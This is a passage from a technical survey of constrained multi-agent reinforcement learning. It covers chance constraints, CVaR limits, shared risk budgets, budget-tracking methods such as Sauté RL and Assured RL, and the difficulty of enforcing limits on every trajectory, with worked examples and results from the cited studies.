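A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) also accounts for the size of a violation. For a level $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the *value at risk* is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least $\beta$. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of outcomes. CVaR distinguishes the two policies from the second section that share a mean cost of 10. At $\beta=0.9$, it is 10 for the policy that always costs 10, and 100 for the one that costs 100 in every tenth episode. Tetteh and Fleming estimated CVaR at this level when they averaged the ten most costly of 100 episodes. CVaR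 equals the mean at $\beta=0$ and approaches the largest possible cost as $\beta$ approaches 1.

### Dividing a shared allowance

A whole-trajectory limit for a whole team covers many possible violations, one for each step and each agent or pair of agents. The usual way to handle it is to give each possible violation its own share $\delta_k$ of the allowance, with the shares adding up to $\delta$. The *union bound* shows why this is safe:

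$$\mathbb{P}[\text{at least one violation}]\le\sum_k\mathbb{P}[\text{violation }k]\le\sum_k\delta_k=\delta.$$

The first sum is the expected number of violations, which the second section used to bound the same probability. The bound holds without independence, but it overcounts trajectories with several violations. The overcount is small when violations are independent and the allowance is small. For example, ten agents that each have a 0.1% chance of a violation have a combined chance of 0.996%, against an allowance of 1%. The overcount is much larger when violations cluster. Suppose a designer divides an allowance of 5% equally over 50 steps, and two cars that are too close at one step are too close at all of them. The chance of any violation is then at most 0.1%, a fiftieth of what the designer meant to allow.

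Fixed shares are also wasted when an agent doesn't need them. A robot alone in a corridor can't pass its share to two robots that meet at a door. One alternative is to limit only the sum. According to Wachi and colleagues, Ono and co-authors replace the whole-trajectory constraint with such a limit. This is an expected-cost constraint with a small budget, so ordinary algorithms can handle it and decide where to use the budget, but the sum still overcounts.

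For collisions, each share of the allowed risk belongs to a pair of agents, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so dividing a 5% risk equally over 50 steps leaves each pair about 0.002% per step. The union bound also holds for unequal divisions, so the designer has to decide which agents may take more of the risk.

### Two changes to the penalty

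Tabas and colleagues show that a primal-dual method can enforce a discounted chance constraint or a CVaR limit if the designer changes the penalty. Their original penalty uses $C(s)$, which is positive in unsafe states, and keeps only the mean of $C(s)$ at or below 0.

The first change replaces $C(s)$ with an indicator of violation minus a tolerance:

$$\mathbf{1}[C(s)\ge\alpha]-\delta.$$

The method then keeps the mean of this new quantity at or below 0. The mean of an indicator is a probability, so the result is a discounted chance constraint:

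$$\mathbb{P}_{s\sim\mu_\gamma^\pi}[C(s)\ge\alpha]\le\delta.$$

The second change uses the positive part of the excess over $\alpha$, again minus a tolerance:

$$\big(C(s)-\alpha\big)_+-\delta.$$

If the mean of this penalty is at most 0, then for any $\alpha\ge0$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)\le\alpha+\frac{\delta}{1-\beta}.$$

To see why, note that the average of $C$ over the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of discounted time is $\alpha$ plus the average of $C-\alpha$ over that time. Replacing $C-\alpha$ with its positive part cannot lower this average, and neither can adding in the positive excess from the rest of the time. The total positive excess is at most $\delta$, and dividing it by $1-\beta$ gives the second term, $\delta/(1-\beta)$.

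The power line from the second section shows the difference. It runs 40 kilowatts under its rating for 90% of the discounted time and 360 kilowatts over it for the rest. With $\alpha=0$, the indicator averages 0.1, which violates any tolerance below 10%. The positive excess averages 36 kilowatts, so at $\beta=0.9$ the bound is $36/0.1=360$ kilowatts, which is the average overload in the worst tenth of the time.

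When there are several constraints, Tabas and colleagues suggest using a single indicator to limit the chance of violating any of them. However, they define it to be 1 only when every cost exceeds its tolerance, so the constraint limits the chance of a much rarer event. The indicator has to be 1 when at least one cost exceeds its tolerance.

They tested both changes on two simulated agents moving in a plane. Each agent earned more reward the closer it came to its own landmark, and the sum of all their position coordinates had to stay at or below 0. The landmarks lay outside this region, so the agents couldn't both reach their goals without violating the limit. In the chance-constraint test, the threshold $\alpha$ and the tolerance $\delta$ were both 0.1, with five training runs per method. The indicator penalty enforced the limit better than the original penalty. With either penalty, estimating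 future reward and future cost separately and combining them using the current Lagrange multiplier also gave safer policies throughout training.

In the CVaR test, with $\beta=0.9$ and again five runs, the modified penalty brought the bound to its target. The bound was nearly tight because the team had chosen $\alpha$ using the value at risk measured in a trial run. The original penalty limits only the average, yet it produced lower risk. It also produced lower reward, and Tabas and colleagues call that policy overly conservative. The risk was probably lower because the original limit was stricter, since it holds the mean at 0 while the modified penalty lets the worst tenth of outcomes average more than 0.

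The probability in these results is measured over discounted time and is not the chance that a trajectory ever violates the limit. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first step has a weight of 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows every trajectory to begin with a violation. Alternatively, it allows every trajectory to stay in violation from step 459 onwards. To guarantee at most a 10% chance of any violation in the first 100 steps with this kind of constraint, a designer would need a tolerance of about 0.00037.

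The algorithm still handles either penalty as an expected cost, so the oscillation and the duality gap from earlier sections remain. In the two-agent game, the indicator penalty with $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$ is identical to the original penalty.

### Why a whole-trajectory limit needs memory

A whole-trajectory chance constraint can also apply to accumulated cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study this form for a single agent:

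$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]\ge1-\delta.$$

An expected total is a sum of expected costs, so an agent can weigh the next action without knowing how much cost has already accrued. To control the probability that the total crosses a threshold, the agent needs that information. Suppose the limit is 10 and two trajectories reach the same state, one with an accrued cost of 2 and the other with 9.5. An action that costs 1 keeps the first trajectory within the limit but pushes the second over it, and a policy that depends only on the state can't treat the two differently.

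Lu and Yi show that the state, the remaining budget $b$ and the step number $h$ are enough to work out the chance of a violation. Leaving out their rounding, write $q_h(s,b)$ for the probability that the total eventually exceeds the budget. If the policy picks action $a$, then

$$q_h(s,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q_{h+1}\big(s',\,b-\gamma^h c(s,a)\big).$$

At a final step $H$, the value is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 otherwise, and applying the formula backwards from there gives all earlier values. To keep the calculation finite, the method stops at a step after which little discounted cost can remain and sets aside enough budget to cover it. It also rounds the budget down and every charge up. These approximations can make a safe policy look unsafe, but never the reverse.

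Remembering the remaining budget turns the chance constraint back into an expected-cost constraint, with a single cost of 1 at the end if the budget has run out. It also makes the problem much larger, because every state needs a separate entry for each budget level and step. Lu and Yi also prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. With several agents, the remaining budget depends on everyone's actions, so agents that see only their own costs can't compute it unless someone tracks the total and announces it.

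For learning, Lu and Yi assume that the algorithm can sample any state and action, that each state-action pair leads to only a few possible next states, and that a solver for the planning problem is available. The algorithm estimates each transition once, builds a confidence region around the estimate, and uses the worst case in that region to compute $q$. Under these assumptions, the policy the algorithm returns satisfies the original chance constraint with high probability, without requiring a particular noise distribution.

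The method was tested on a battery in a simulated power network, with at most a 15% chance that discounted overload would exceed a threshold. The comparison method limited expected overload to 15% of the threshold, which by Markov's inequality guarantees that the chance of exceeding it is at most 15%. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the new method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost limit excluded that policy, and even with perfect knowledge of the network, the best policy it allowed earned about 0.2% less. The comparison method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. On this benchmark, the stricter expected-cost limit reduced reward only slightly but made learning much harder.

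### Games with chance constraints

Research on robots and cars takes a different approach to chance constraints with several agents, usually starting from a known model of how the vehicles move and an assumption about the noise. Researchers can then replace the limit on a probability with an ordinary limit on the average position that includes a safety margin.

Zhong, Shimizu and Chen (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, require each constraint at each step to hold with probability 0.95. They assume Gaussian noise in both the motion and the sensors, and all the agents receive the same sensor readings. The motion can be nonlinear, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation around a planned path and solves the resulting game, then repeats this from the new path. Let $g$ be a linearised constraint that is safe at or below 0, $\bar x_t$ the expected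 state and $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of $g$. The chance constraint becomes

$$g(\bar x_t)+\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\,\sigma_t\le0,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\delta=0.05$ the margin is 1.64 standard deviations. An outer loop raises a price and a quadratic penalty until the planned path satisfies these limits.

Zhong and colleagues ran 100 noisy trials in each of three driving scenarios (a lane merge, an intersection and a roundabout). The most frequently violated constraint failed 18, 16 and 18 times respectively, although a 5% limit allows about five failures. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. The linear approximation is probably the cause, and they acknowledge that it provides no strict guarantee.

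All constraints held together in only 48%, 51% and 51% of the trials. Much of this shortfall comes from limiting the probability of violation at each step separately. Even a single constraint that has an independent 0.95 probability of holding at each of 20 steps will hold at all of them only 36% of the time. Zhong and colleagues suggest dividing the allowed probability of violation among the constraints. At the intersection, a rival method with a large fixed penalty satisfied all constraints in 65% of trials, but two of the three cars in its plan turned back instead of crossing.

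*Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of any violation over 50 steps to 5% and divides that 5% equally among all the constraints at every step. For three cars, counting only the collision limits, each share is about 0.03%, and the margin grows to 3.4 standard deviations. Each share is 150 times smaller than the full 5%, but the margin only about doubles, because the probability of a Gaussian deviation falls rapidly as its size increases.

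Their guarantee assumes linear motion and Gaussian noise of known size. It also assumes that each agent's own problem has no duality gap, whatever the other agents do, and they concede that the condition known to ensure this appears too strong for their setting. Under these assumptions, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium that satisfies the chance constraints, but such a result is not guaranteed if the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations.

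Another weakness of the proof is that Ren and colleagues calculate how uncertainty spreads as if the agents didn't react to disturbances, even though the agents' policies respond to the actual state. Such feedback often reduces the spread, which would make the margin wider than necessary, but it may not do so when each agent pursues its own goal. The correction is simple, because the strength of the feedback doesn't depend on the price and a designer can compute the true spread beforehand.

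Two of 100 simulations of three cars at an intersection had collisions, which is within the 5% limit. This doesn't confirm that the method meets the limit, because a method with a true collision rate of 6% would still produce two or fewer collisions in 100 trials about 6% of the time. A planner that controlled one car and treated the others as moving obstacles had no collisions, but the cars took twice as long to reach their goals. Ren and colleagues also ran real robots 50 times without a collision. They warn that the guarantee may fail if the noise isn't Gaussian, for instance because the model of the robots is wrong.

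*Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints* (Yadollahi, Kebriaei and Soudjani, 2025) drops the Gaussian assumption. The distribution of the noise $w$ may be unknown, but there must be a known decreasing function $h$ such that smooth functions of $w$ differ from their mean by more than $\theta$ with probability at most $h(\theta)$. Gaussian noise and many other distributions have this property.

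Let $\xi(u,w)$ be a constraint that is safe at or below 0 when the agents take actions $u$, and let $\delta$ be the tolerated probability. The chance constraint then follows from a stricter limit on an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_w[\xi(u,w)]+h^{-1}(\delta)\le0.$$

If this holds, $\xi$ can become positive only by rising more than $h^{-1}(\delta)$ above its mean, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The margin may be wider than necessary, because it must work for every distribution that $h$ covers.

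The motion must again be linear, and each agent commits to all its actions at the start instead of reacting to events. The algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the stricter game with probability one over the random samples used in the calculation. Agents playing that equilibrium may still break the original limit with probability up to $\delta$. It is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game, because an agent might do somewhat better under the original, looser limit.

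Yadollahi and colleagues apply the method to 20 households that share a battery for 24 hours, with a 10% tolerance for leaving its permitted charge range. The algorithm converged in simulation, but they don't report how often the battery left the range.

### When the permitted probability goes to zero

Under Gaussian noise, the safety margin grows without limit as the permitted probability of violation shrinks. It is 1.64 standard deviations at 5%, 3.09 at 0.1% and 4.75 at one in a million. At zero it is infinite, because Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no plan can meet the limit. Ren and colleagues note that even nonzero tolerances below their 5% may be infeasible. If the noise is bounded, a finite margin is enough even at zero tolerance, and the limit then holds with probability one.

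The number of trials a designer needs also grows without limit as the allowed violation probability $\delta$ approaches zero. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most $\delta$ takes about $3/\delta$ trials even if none of them has a violation, which is 3,000 trials for 0.1% and three million for one in a million. For the method by Lu and Yi, the number of samples grows with the inverse square of a margin in the violation probability. That margin can't exceed $\delta$, so the number of samples grows at least as fast as $1/\delta^2$. As with the Slater condition, a limit of zero leaves no room for a margin.

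### How bad a violation may be

A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds the budget, but not by how much. With a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 1%, a policy that exceeds the budget in one trajectory out of a hundred satisfies the constraint whether that trajectory costs 11 or a million. CVaR distinguishes these cases, but because it averages over the worst outcomes, a limit on it can still allow rare large costs. For a cost that is never negative, a limit of 50 on CVaR at $\beta=0.9$ allows a cost of 1,000 in up to 0.5% of trajectories, compared with up to 5% for the same limit on the mean.

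A chance constraint can even give agents an incentive to make a violation worse. Suppose the two agents play their game ten times, and the chance of any collision over the ten rounds may be at most 1/2. In the first round, each independently picks action 2 with probability $\sqrt{1/2}$, so they collide half the time. If they don't collide, they pick action 1 in the remaining nine rounds. If they do, that run already counts as a violation and further collisions don't affect the constraint, so they collide in all nine remaining rounds. They earn about 34.6 on average, compared with 30 if they never collide. This policy satisfies the chance constraint, although half of all runs contain ten collisions.

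## What does it take to keep a limit on every trajectory?

A limit on every trajectory excludes that policy, because half of its runs break the limit and the other half can't make up for them. To meet such a limit, the agents have to keep track of the cost they have already accumulated, and the designer has to check that some policy can meet it.

### Limits that hold with probability one

An almost-sure constraint can apply to the final total, to the running total or to every state.

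| The limit applies to | Formula |
|---|---|
| The final total | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\le d\big]=1$ |
| The running total (an *anytime constraint*) | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{k=0}^{t}c(s_k,\mathbf{a}_k)\le d\ \text{for all}\ t\le H\big]=1$ |
| Every state | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t\notin S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for all}\ t\le H\big]=1$ |

A limit on the final total cost differs from a limit on the running total only when a cost can be negative. If costs are never negative, the running total can't fall, so a trajectory that ends within budget was within budget at every step. Recharging a battery is an example of a negative cost. Suppose an electric car has a 50 kilowatt-hour battery, and its planned route uses 60 kilowatt-hours before a charging stop that returns 20. The final total of 40 is within the limit, but the car runs out of charge before it reaches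 the stop.

Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total is then equivalent to a limit on each step, where the cost of the next step may not exceed the remaining budget. That threshold depends on what has happened so far, so a designer can't set it in advance as a fixed number.

In a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, "with probability one" means that every trajectory that can occur complies, however unlikely it is. If a skid breaks the limit, a policy that reduces the chance of a skid from 10% to one in a billion still violates the constraint, and no amount of reward can make up for that.

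### Tracking the remaining budget

An almost-sure limit requires memory, like the chance constraint on accumulated cost in the last section. Castellano and colleagues show this with a small example. An agent can go left, which earns reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Total damage must never exceed $\Delta$ units. The best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state can't keep track of past damage. If it goes left with any positive probability, it will sometimes do so more than $\Delta$ times, so the only such policy that satisfies the limit always goes right.

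With an expected-cost constraint, the agent wouldn't need to count the damage. For $\Delta=3$, it could go left with probability 3/4 each time, which causes 3 units of damage on average. But it would exceed 3 units in $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%, of episodes. If each move to the left is worth 1, this policy and the one that counts both earn 3 on average, so in this case the stricter limit requires memory but doesn't reduce the average reward.

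A counter is all the memory that is required. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and update it after every step:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by the discount factor accounts for the lower weight of later costs. The budget has not been exceeded as long as $z_t\ge0$. The table below tracks a budget of 10 with $\gamma=0.9$.

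| Step | Budget before the step | Cost | Budget after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 4 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 0 | 7.41 |
| 2 | 7.41 | 5 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 3 | −0.36 |

The discounted total is $4+0+4.05+2.19=10.24$, so the last step breaks the limit. The budget grew at step 1 because the agent incurred no cost and later costs are discounted more heavily.

This growth means that a discounted limit can permit endless harm even when it holds with probability one. At $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 10 grows to just over 100 if the agent incurs no cost for 230 steps. The agent can then incur a cost of 1 at every step forever, since $(100-1)/0.99=100$. In experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor for costs to 1 for their own method, so the limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs.

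### From an infinite penalty to a finite one

Once the budget is part of the state, the constraint can move into the reward. With the signs reversed, because Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_n(s_t,z_t,\mathbf{a}_t)=\begin{cases}r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)&\text{if }z_t\ge0,\\-n&\text{if }z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

The remaining problem is unconstrained, so any standard learning algorithm can work on it. It has no Lagrange multiplier to tune, so the policy and multiplier no longer oscillate.

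The safety theorem applies to an infinite penalty, $n=\infty$. Any policy with a finite value under this penalty must have zero probability of overspending, since any chance of overspending would make its value $-\infty$. The best such policy is therefore the best policy that meets the almost-sure limit. A computer can't train on an infinite penalty, so in practice $n$ is a finite number such as 200. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values converge as $n$ grows, but they acknowledge that the policy for a large $n$ may not always approximate the safe one well.

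A finite penalty again allows extra reward to outweigh the risk of a violation. Suppose an action earns an extra reward of 1 but has probability $p$ of exhausting the budget with 50 steps left. Ignoring discounting and lost reward, the expected penalty at $n=200$ is $50 \times 200p = 10{,}000p$, so the action is worth taking whenever $p$ is below 0.01%. In a finite problem, some finite penalty is always large enough to prevent violations if a safe policy exists. The size needed depends on the smallest probability of a violation, which the designer usually doesn't know.

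Without noise, a modest penalty for violations can be enough to keep a limit on every trajectory. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, prove this for cooperating agents that must reach a target without leaving a safe region, with episodes that end at the first violation. Suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 1, a violation carries a penalty greater than 1, and the designer scales the penalties for fuel use so that they total less than 1. Every successful run then has a positive score, while any run with a violation has a negative one.

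This argument fails when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a cautious route scores 0.2, and a risky one scores 0.9 but hits an obstacle 5% of the time, when a penalty of 1.1 replaces the score. The risky route still averages 0.80. The penalty would have to exceed 13.1 to make the cautious route better on average, or about 1,400 if the risk were 0.05%.

Very large penalties also cause problems. Sootla and colleagues varied the penalty $n$ in a double-pendulum balancing task with a cost budget of 40.

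| Penalty $n$ | Mean reward | Mean cost | Cost that 5% of trajectories exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

At $n=0$, the only penalty is that the agent stops earning reward once it exceeds its budget, and this kept at least 95% of trajectories within budget. The table doesn't cover the remaining 5%, which matter most for an almost-sure limit. Sootla and colleagues report fewer outlying costs as $n$ rises from 0 to 100, but more again at 10,000 and above, which they attribute to numerical problems.

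Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep the tracked budget but drop the infinite penalty. Their extra state $z$ is the cumulative violation so far, and the penalty $\Phi(z)$ is zero for a surplus, curves upwards for small violations and rises linearly for larger ones. The reward at each step is $r+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1})$. The intermediate penalties cancel when summed over the trajectory, leaving the total reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation. An agent that exceeds its budget loses a bounded amount of reward per unit of violation, and regains it if it later reduces the violation.

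With high probability, their algorithm's total violation over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$. This bound applies to the costs that actually occur, and it implies that the average violation per step goes to zero. The total may still grow indefinitely, so the result is better suited to limits on delay or power consumption than to limits on collisions.

### Results for Sauté RL

In the main experiment, an agent swings a pendulum upright and incurs a cost while the pendulum is in an unsafe range of angles near the top. The budget is 30. Sootla and colleagues added budget tracking to three learning algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC), trained each for 300 epochs with five random seeds, and ran 100 test trajectories per seed. All trajectories of the modified algorithms stayed within the budget, while some trajectories of the Lagrangian versions and Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded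 it.

Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one. But by the $3/\delta$ rule from the last section, 500 trajectories without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. For a single seed's policy, tested on 100 trajectories, the rate could be as high as about 3%.

They also recorded costs during training on two other tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid a region, and the cost budget is 10. In Point Goal, a simple robot drives to a target past a hazard, and the budget is 20. Each cell below gives the mean cost, then the cost that one trajectory in a hundred exceeded.

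| Method | Reacher | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sauté | 4.51 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 |
| Lagrangian | 6.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 55.05 |
| PID control of the price | 5.68 / 10.94 | 18.24 / 59.78 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 9.95 / 13.18 | 17.92 / 58.04 |
| Limit on CVaR | 7.81 / 17.41 | 0.93 / 33.02 |

On Reacher, all the methods except Sauté have a mean cost below 10, but some of their trajectories exceed 10. On Point Goal, Sauté earned slightly less reward than the Lagrangian method (2.77 against 2.96). At most 1% of Sauté's trajectories there had any cost, and the mean over all its trajectories was 0.19, so those with a cost averaged at least 19, close to the budget of 20. In separate tests on this task, Sootla and colleagues found a few trajectories over the budget, so Sauté doesn't keep the limit on every trajectory.

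Removing the remaining budget from the state made the double-pendulum policies overly conservative. They left much of the budget unused and earned less reward, presumably because they could not condition their actions on how much remained. Keeping the remaining budget in the state also lets the same policy work with different budgets, because a new budget only changes the starting value. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked at budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

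### Learning which actions can still lead to harm

A penalty discourages violations without identifying which actions make them possible. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, learn that separately from the reward. The environment sends a damage signal $D$, equal to 1 if the last transition was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first damage. A table $B(s,a)$ starts at 0 everywhere. After a transition to $s'$ with signal $D$, the update is

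$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-D)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

The logarithm is 0 if no damage occurs and $-\infty$ if it does, so a single unsafe transition permanently marks a state-action pair as unsafe. A pair is also marked if it leads to a state where every action is marked.

Suppose a robot can stay on a path or step onto a ledge, where going forward and going back each carry a 0.1% risk of a fall. After one fall in each direction, both actions on the ledge have the value $-\infty$. The next time the robot steps onto the ledge, that step also gets the value $-\infty$, and from then on the robot stays on the path. In the exact solution, an action has the value $-\infty$ when every policy that could follow it has a nonzero probability of a violation.

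Unlike primal-dual methods, this form of learning can bound the total number of episodes with damage. Suppose a safe policy exists from the start and the agent never picks a marked action while an unmarked one is available. Every episode with damage then marks at least one new state-action pair, so there can't be more such episodes than pairs. With 1,000 states and five actions, the maximum is 5,000. In a primal-dual method, an oscillating multiplier can cause violations indefinitely.

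The agent still has to cause damage to learn, and a value of 0 means only that no damage has been observed yet. An action with a 0.1% risk of damage per trial has a 37% chance of causing none in 1,000 trials. A single false alarm from a sensor can also permanently ban a harmless action.

In their later work, Castellano and colleagues extend the idea to a budget of several units of damage. They define $k^*(s,a)$ as the smallest remaining budget with which an agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain to stay within the limit. It satisfies

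$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'\ \text{possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage. Starting from zero everywhere and applying this formula repeatedly gives the right values. A policy then meets the limit exactly when it gives zero probability to every action whose $k^*$ exceeds the remaining budget.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a one-step version of the same condition in a proof. When the state includes the accumulated cost, a policy that meets the limit never takes an action that might immediately push the total over the budget. Looking one step ahead isn't enough for choosing actions, though. Suppose a warehouse robot may scrape a shelf in a narrow aisle, and the only way out may cause another scrape. Entering the aisle then has $k^*=2$, so a robot with one permitted scrape left has to stay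 out, even though entering can't immediately exceed its budget.

The maximum in the formula is taken over all possible next states, regardless of their probabilities. A model with badly wrong probabilities therefore still gives the right $k^*$, as long as it lists the right transitions. If it omits one rare transition, the guarantee may fail.

### How hard is the planning problem?

If costs are whole numbers and the budget is $\Delta$, tracking the total cost so far makes the problem only $\Delta+1$ times larger. With arbitrary costs, the number of possible totals can double at every step. For example, if the agent can skip or accept a cost of 1, then 2, then 4, and so on, every combination of choices gives a different total, and there are more than a billion totals after 30 steps.

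No known method avoids this growth in general, because the problem includes the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard, as a special case. In that case, each step offers the agent one item, and taking it earns a reward equal to its value and incurs a cost equal to its weight. Maximising reward within the budget then means choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within the budget.

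To get an approximate solution over at most $H$ steps, the planner can round every cost up to a multiple of $\varepsilon d/H$. Because costs are only rounded up, a plan that meets the limit with rounded costs also meets it with the true ones. Rounding adds at most $\varepsilon d$ to the total, so the best such plan earns at least as much as any plan whose true total cost stays within $(1-\varepsilon)d$. For 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the planner tracks about 10,000 budget levels. The loss in reward can still be large, for example if reaching the target takes the whole battery.

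With a single budget, checking whether any policy complies is easier than finding the best one, because the formula for $k^*$, with costs in place of damage, gives the answer quickly. The check can be hard when each agent has its own budget. Suppose two vans must divide a list of deliveries, each van has its own battery, and the batteries together hold exactly enough energy. Deciding whether the list can be split is the *partition problem*, which is also NP-hard.

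### A price for every state

Lagrange multipliers can also handle per-state limits if each state has its own multiplier. A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight everywhere, which may be too much on an open road and too little next to a wall. *Feasible Actor-Critic* instead trained a neural network to output a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, but its training oscillated. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that a network makes the familiar oscillation worse because raising the multiplier in one state also changes it in similar states.

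They make two changes. A quadratic penalty with strength $\rho$ reacts to a violation at once, before the multiplier has caught up. And the network no longer follows a gradient. It learns to reproduce a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F^\pi(s)\},$$

where $F^\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of unsafe steps after starting from $s$. In a deterministic system, $F^\pi(s)=0$ means that the policy never enters an unsafe state.

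$F^\pi$ is never negative, so with a limit of zero each multiplier $\rho$ can only stay the same or rise. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues cap $\rho$ at 5 and relax the limit to $F^\pi(s)\le0.1$ to prevent overly cautious policies. At their discount factor of 0.99, the relaxed limit allows a 10% chance of one immediate unsafe step, or one certain unsafe step at step 230 or later. The relaxed limit is an expected-cost constraint for each state. It stops safe starting states from compensating for dangerous ones, but it no longer constrains every trajectory.

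On eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, the method balanced return and cost best overall among the algorithms compared, and it oscillated much less than the earlier network. The learned multipliers were also plausible, since around obstacles they rose with the robot's speed, and a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The results are averages over episodes, so they can't show how often single episodes broke the limit.

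The convergence proof assumes that the cost is convex in the policy and the reward is concave. Both assumptions can fail when agents act independently. In the two-agent game, the expected cost $pq$ isn't convex in the two probabilities, and the reward isn't concave.

### Which agent gives way?

A product policy multiplies the agents' individual action probabilities, so it rules out a forbidden joint action only if at least one agent never takes its part in that action.

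In the two-agent game, this means $p=0$ or $q=0$. If agent 2 never plays action 2, the reward is $3-p$, which is highest when agent 1 never plays it either. The best reward is therefore 3. Under the expected-cost limit of 1/2, independent agents can get 3.09, and agents with a shared coin can get 3.5. "Always (1,1)" is also the only constrained Nash equilibrium, whereas in the priced game "always collide" was an equilibrium at every price up to 2.

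Many neural-network policies can't satisfy the condition as they stand, because their output layer gives every action a positive probability. If both agents independently play action 2 1% of the time, they collide once in 10,000 games on average. Satisfying the condition requires setting the probability to exactly zero, for instance by removing the action from the list of choices or by using a shield.

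One advantage of an almost-sure constraint is that agents with a shared reward lose nothing by acting independently, provided the problem is finite and they all observe the state and the remaining budget. Once the designer removes every joint action that could lead to a violation, the problem has no constraints left, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal, as with a fixed Lagrange multiplier. The gap of 0.41 in the expected-cost problem therefore does not arise here.

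When rewards differ, the limit doesn't determine who gives way. At the junction where each car earns 1 for going, only one car may ever go. The two equilibria are "the first car goes" and "the second car goes", and in each the other car earns nothing. Under the expected-cost limit, even the worse-off car could earn 1/2. The cars can't each flip a coin to decide whether to go, because they would collide a quarter of the time. They can take turns if they see a traffic light or a common clock.

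Learning separately doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose each car keeps its own barrier table and records only its own action. After one collision, both cars mark "go" as unsafe and wait forever, although one could safely go. A table over joint actions would ban only the pair in which both go.

The junction also shows why such limits make it hard to prove that an equilibrium exists. The first car may go as often as it likes if the second never goes, but it can never go if the second goes with even a one-in-a-million probability. Proofs based on the Slater condition rule out such an abrupt shrinking of the set of permitted policies.

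### Sharing a budget

When agents share a budget, the same condition applies to their total cost. Suppose two robots share a budget $d$, can't observe each other, and have independent costs. If their costs can reach $M_1$ and $M_2$, both maximums can occur in the same run, so the limit holds on every trajectory only if $M_1+M_2\le d$. Without communication, the robots have to divide the budget in advance.

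Dividing the budget between robots can waste much of it. Suppose two robots have a total budget of 10 units, and each is independently given a light job that uses 2 units or a heavy job that uses 8, with equal probability. Either robot may refuse its job. If each robot gets 5 units, neither can ever do a heavy job. If one gets 8 units and the other gets 2, they can do a heavy job in half of all runs. If they report their jobs and pool the budget, they can do one in 75% of runs.

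Agents that act at the same moment can exceed a shared budget even if each knows how much is left. With 1 unit left, two robots may each see that an action with cost 1 is within the budget, and both take it, for a total cost of 2. They need a rule for who may use the remaining budget, such as a fixed order or a reservation that one robot makes before it acts.

If agents play the two-agent game ten times with at most one collision allowed in total, their best plan is to collide once and play (1,1) in the other nine games, for a total of 31. The Lagrangian game's almost-sure guarantee is weaker because it covers only the long-run average cost, so collisions can continue forever.

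### When no policy qualifies

An almost-sure limit may be impossible to satisfy, as with the Gaussian noise in the last section. The barrier value is then $-\infty$ for every action, so the agent cannot use it to choose between them. An infinite penalty has the same problem, because a policy that collides once in a million trips scores $-\infty$, just like one that always collides.

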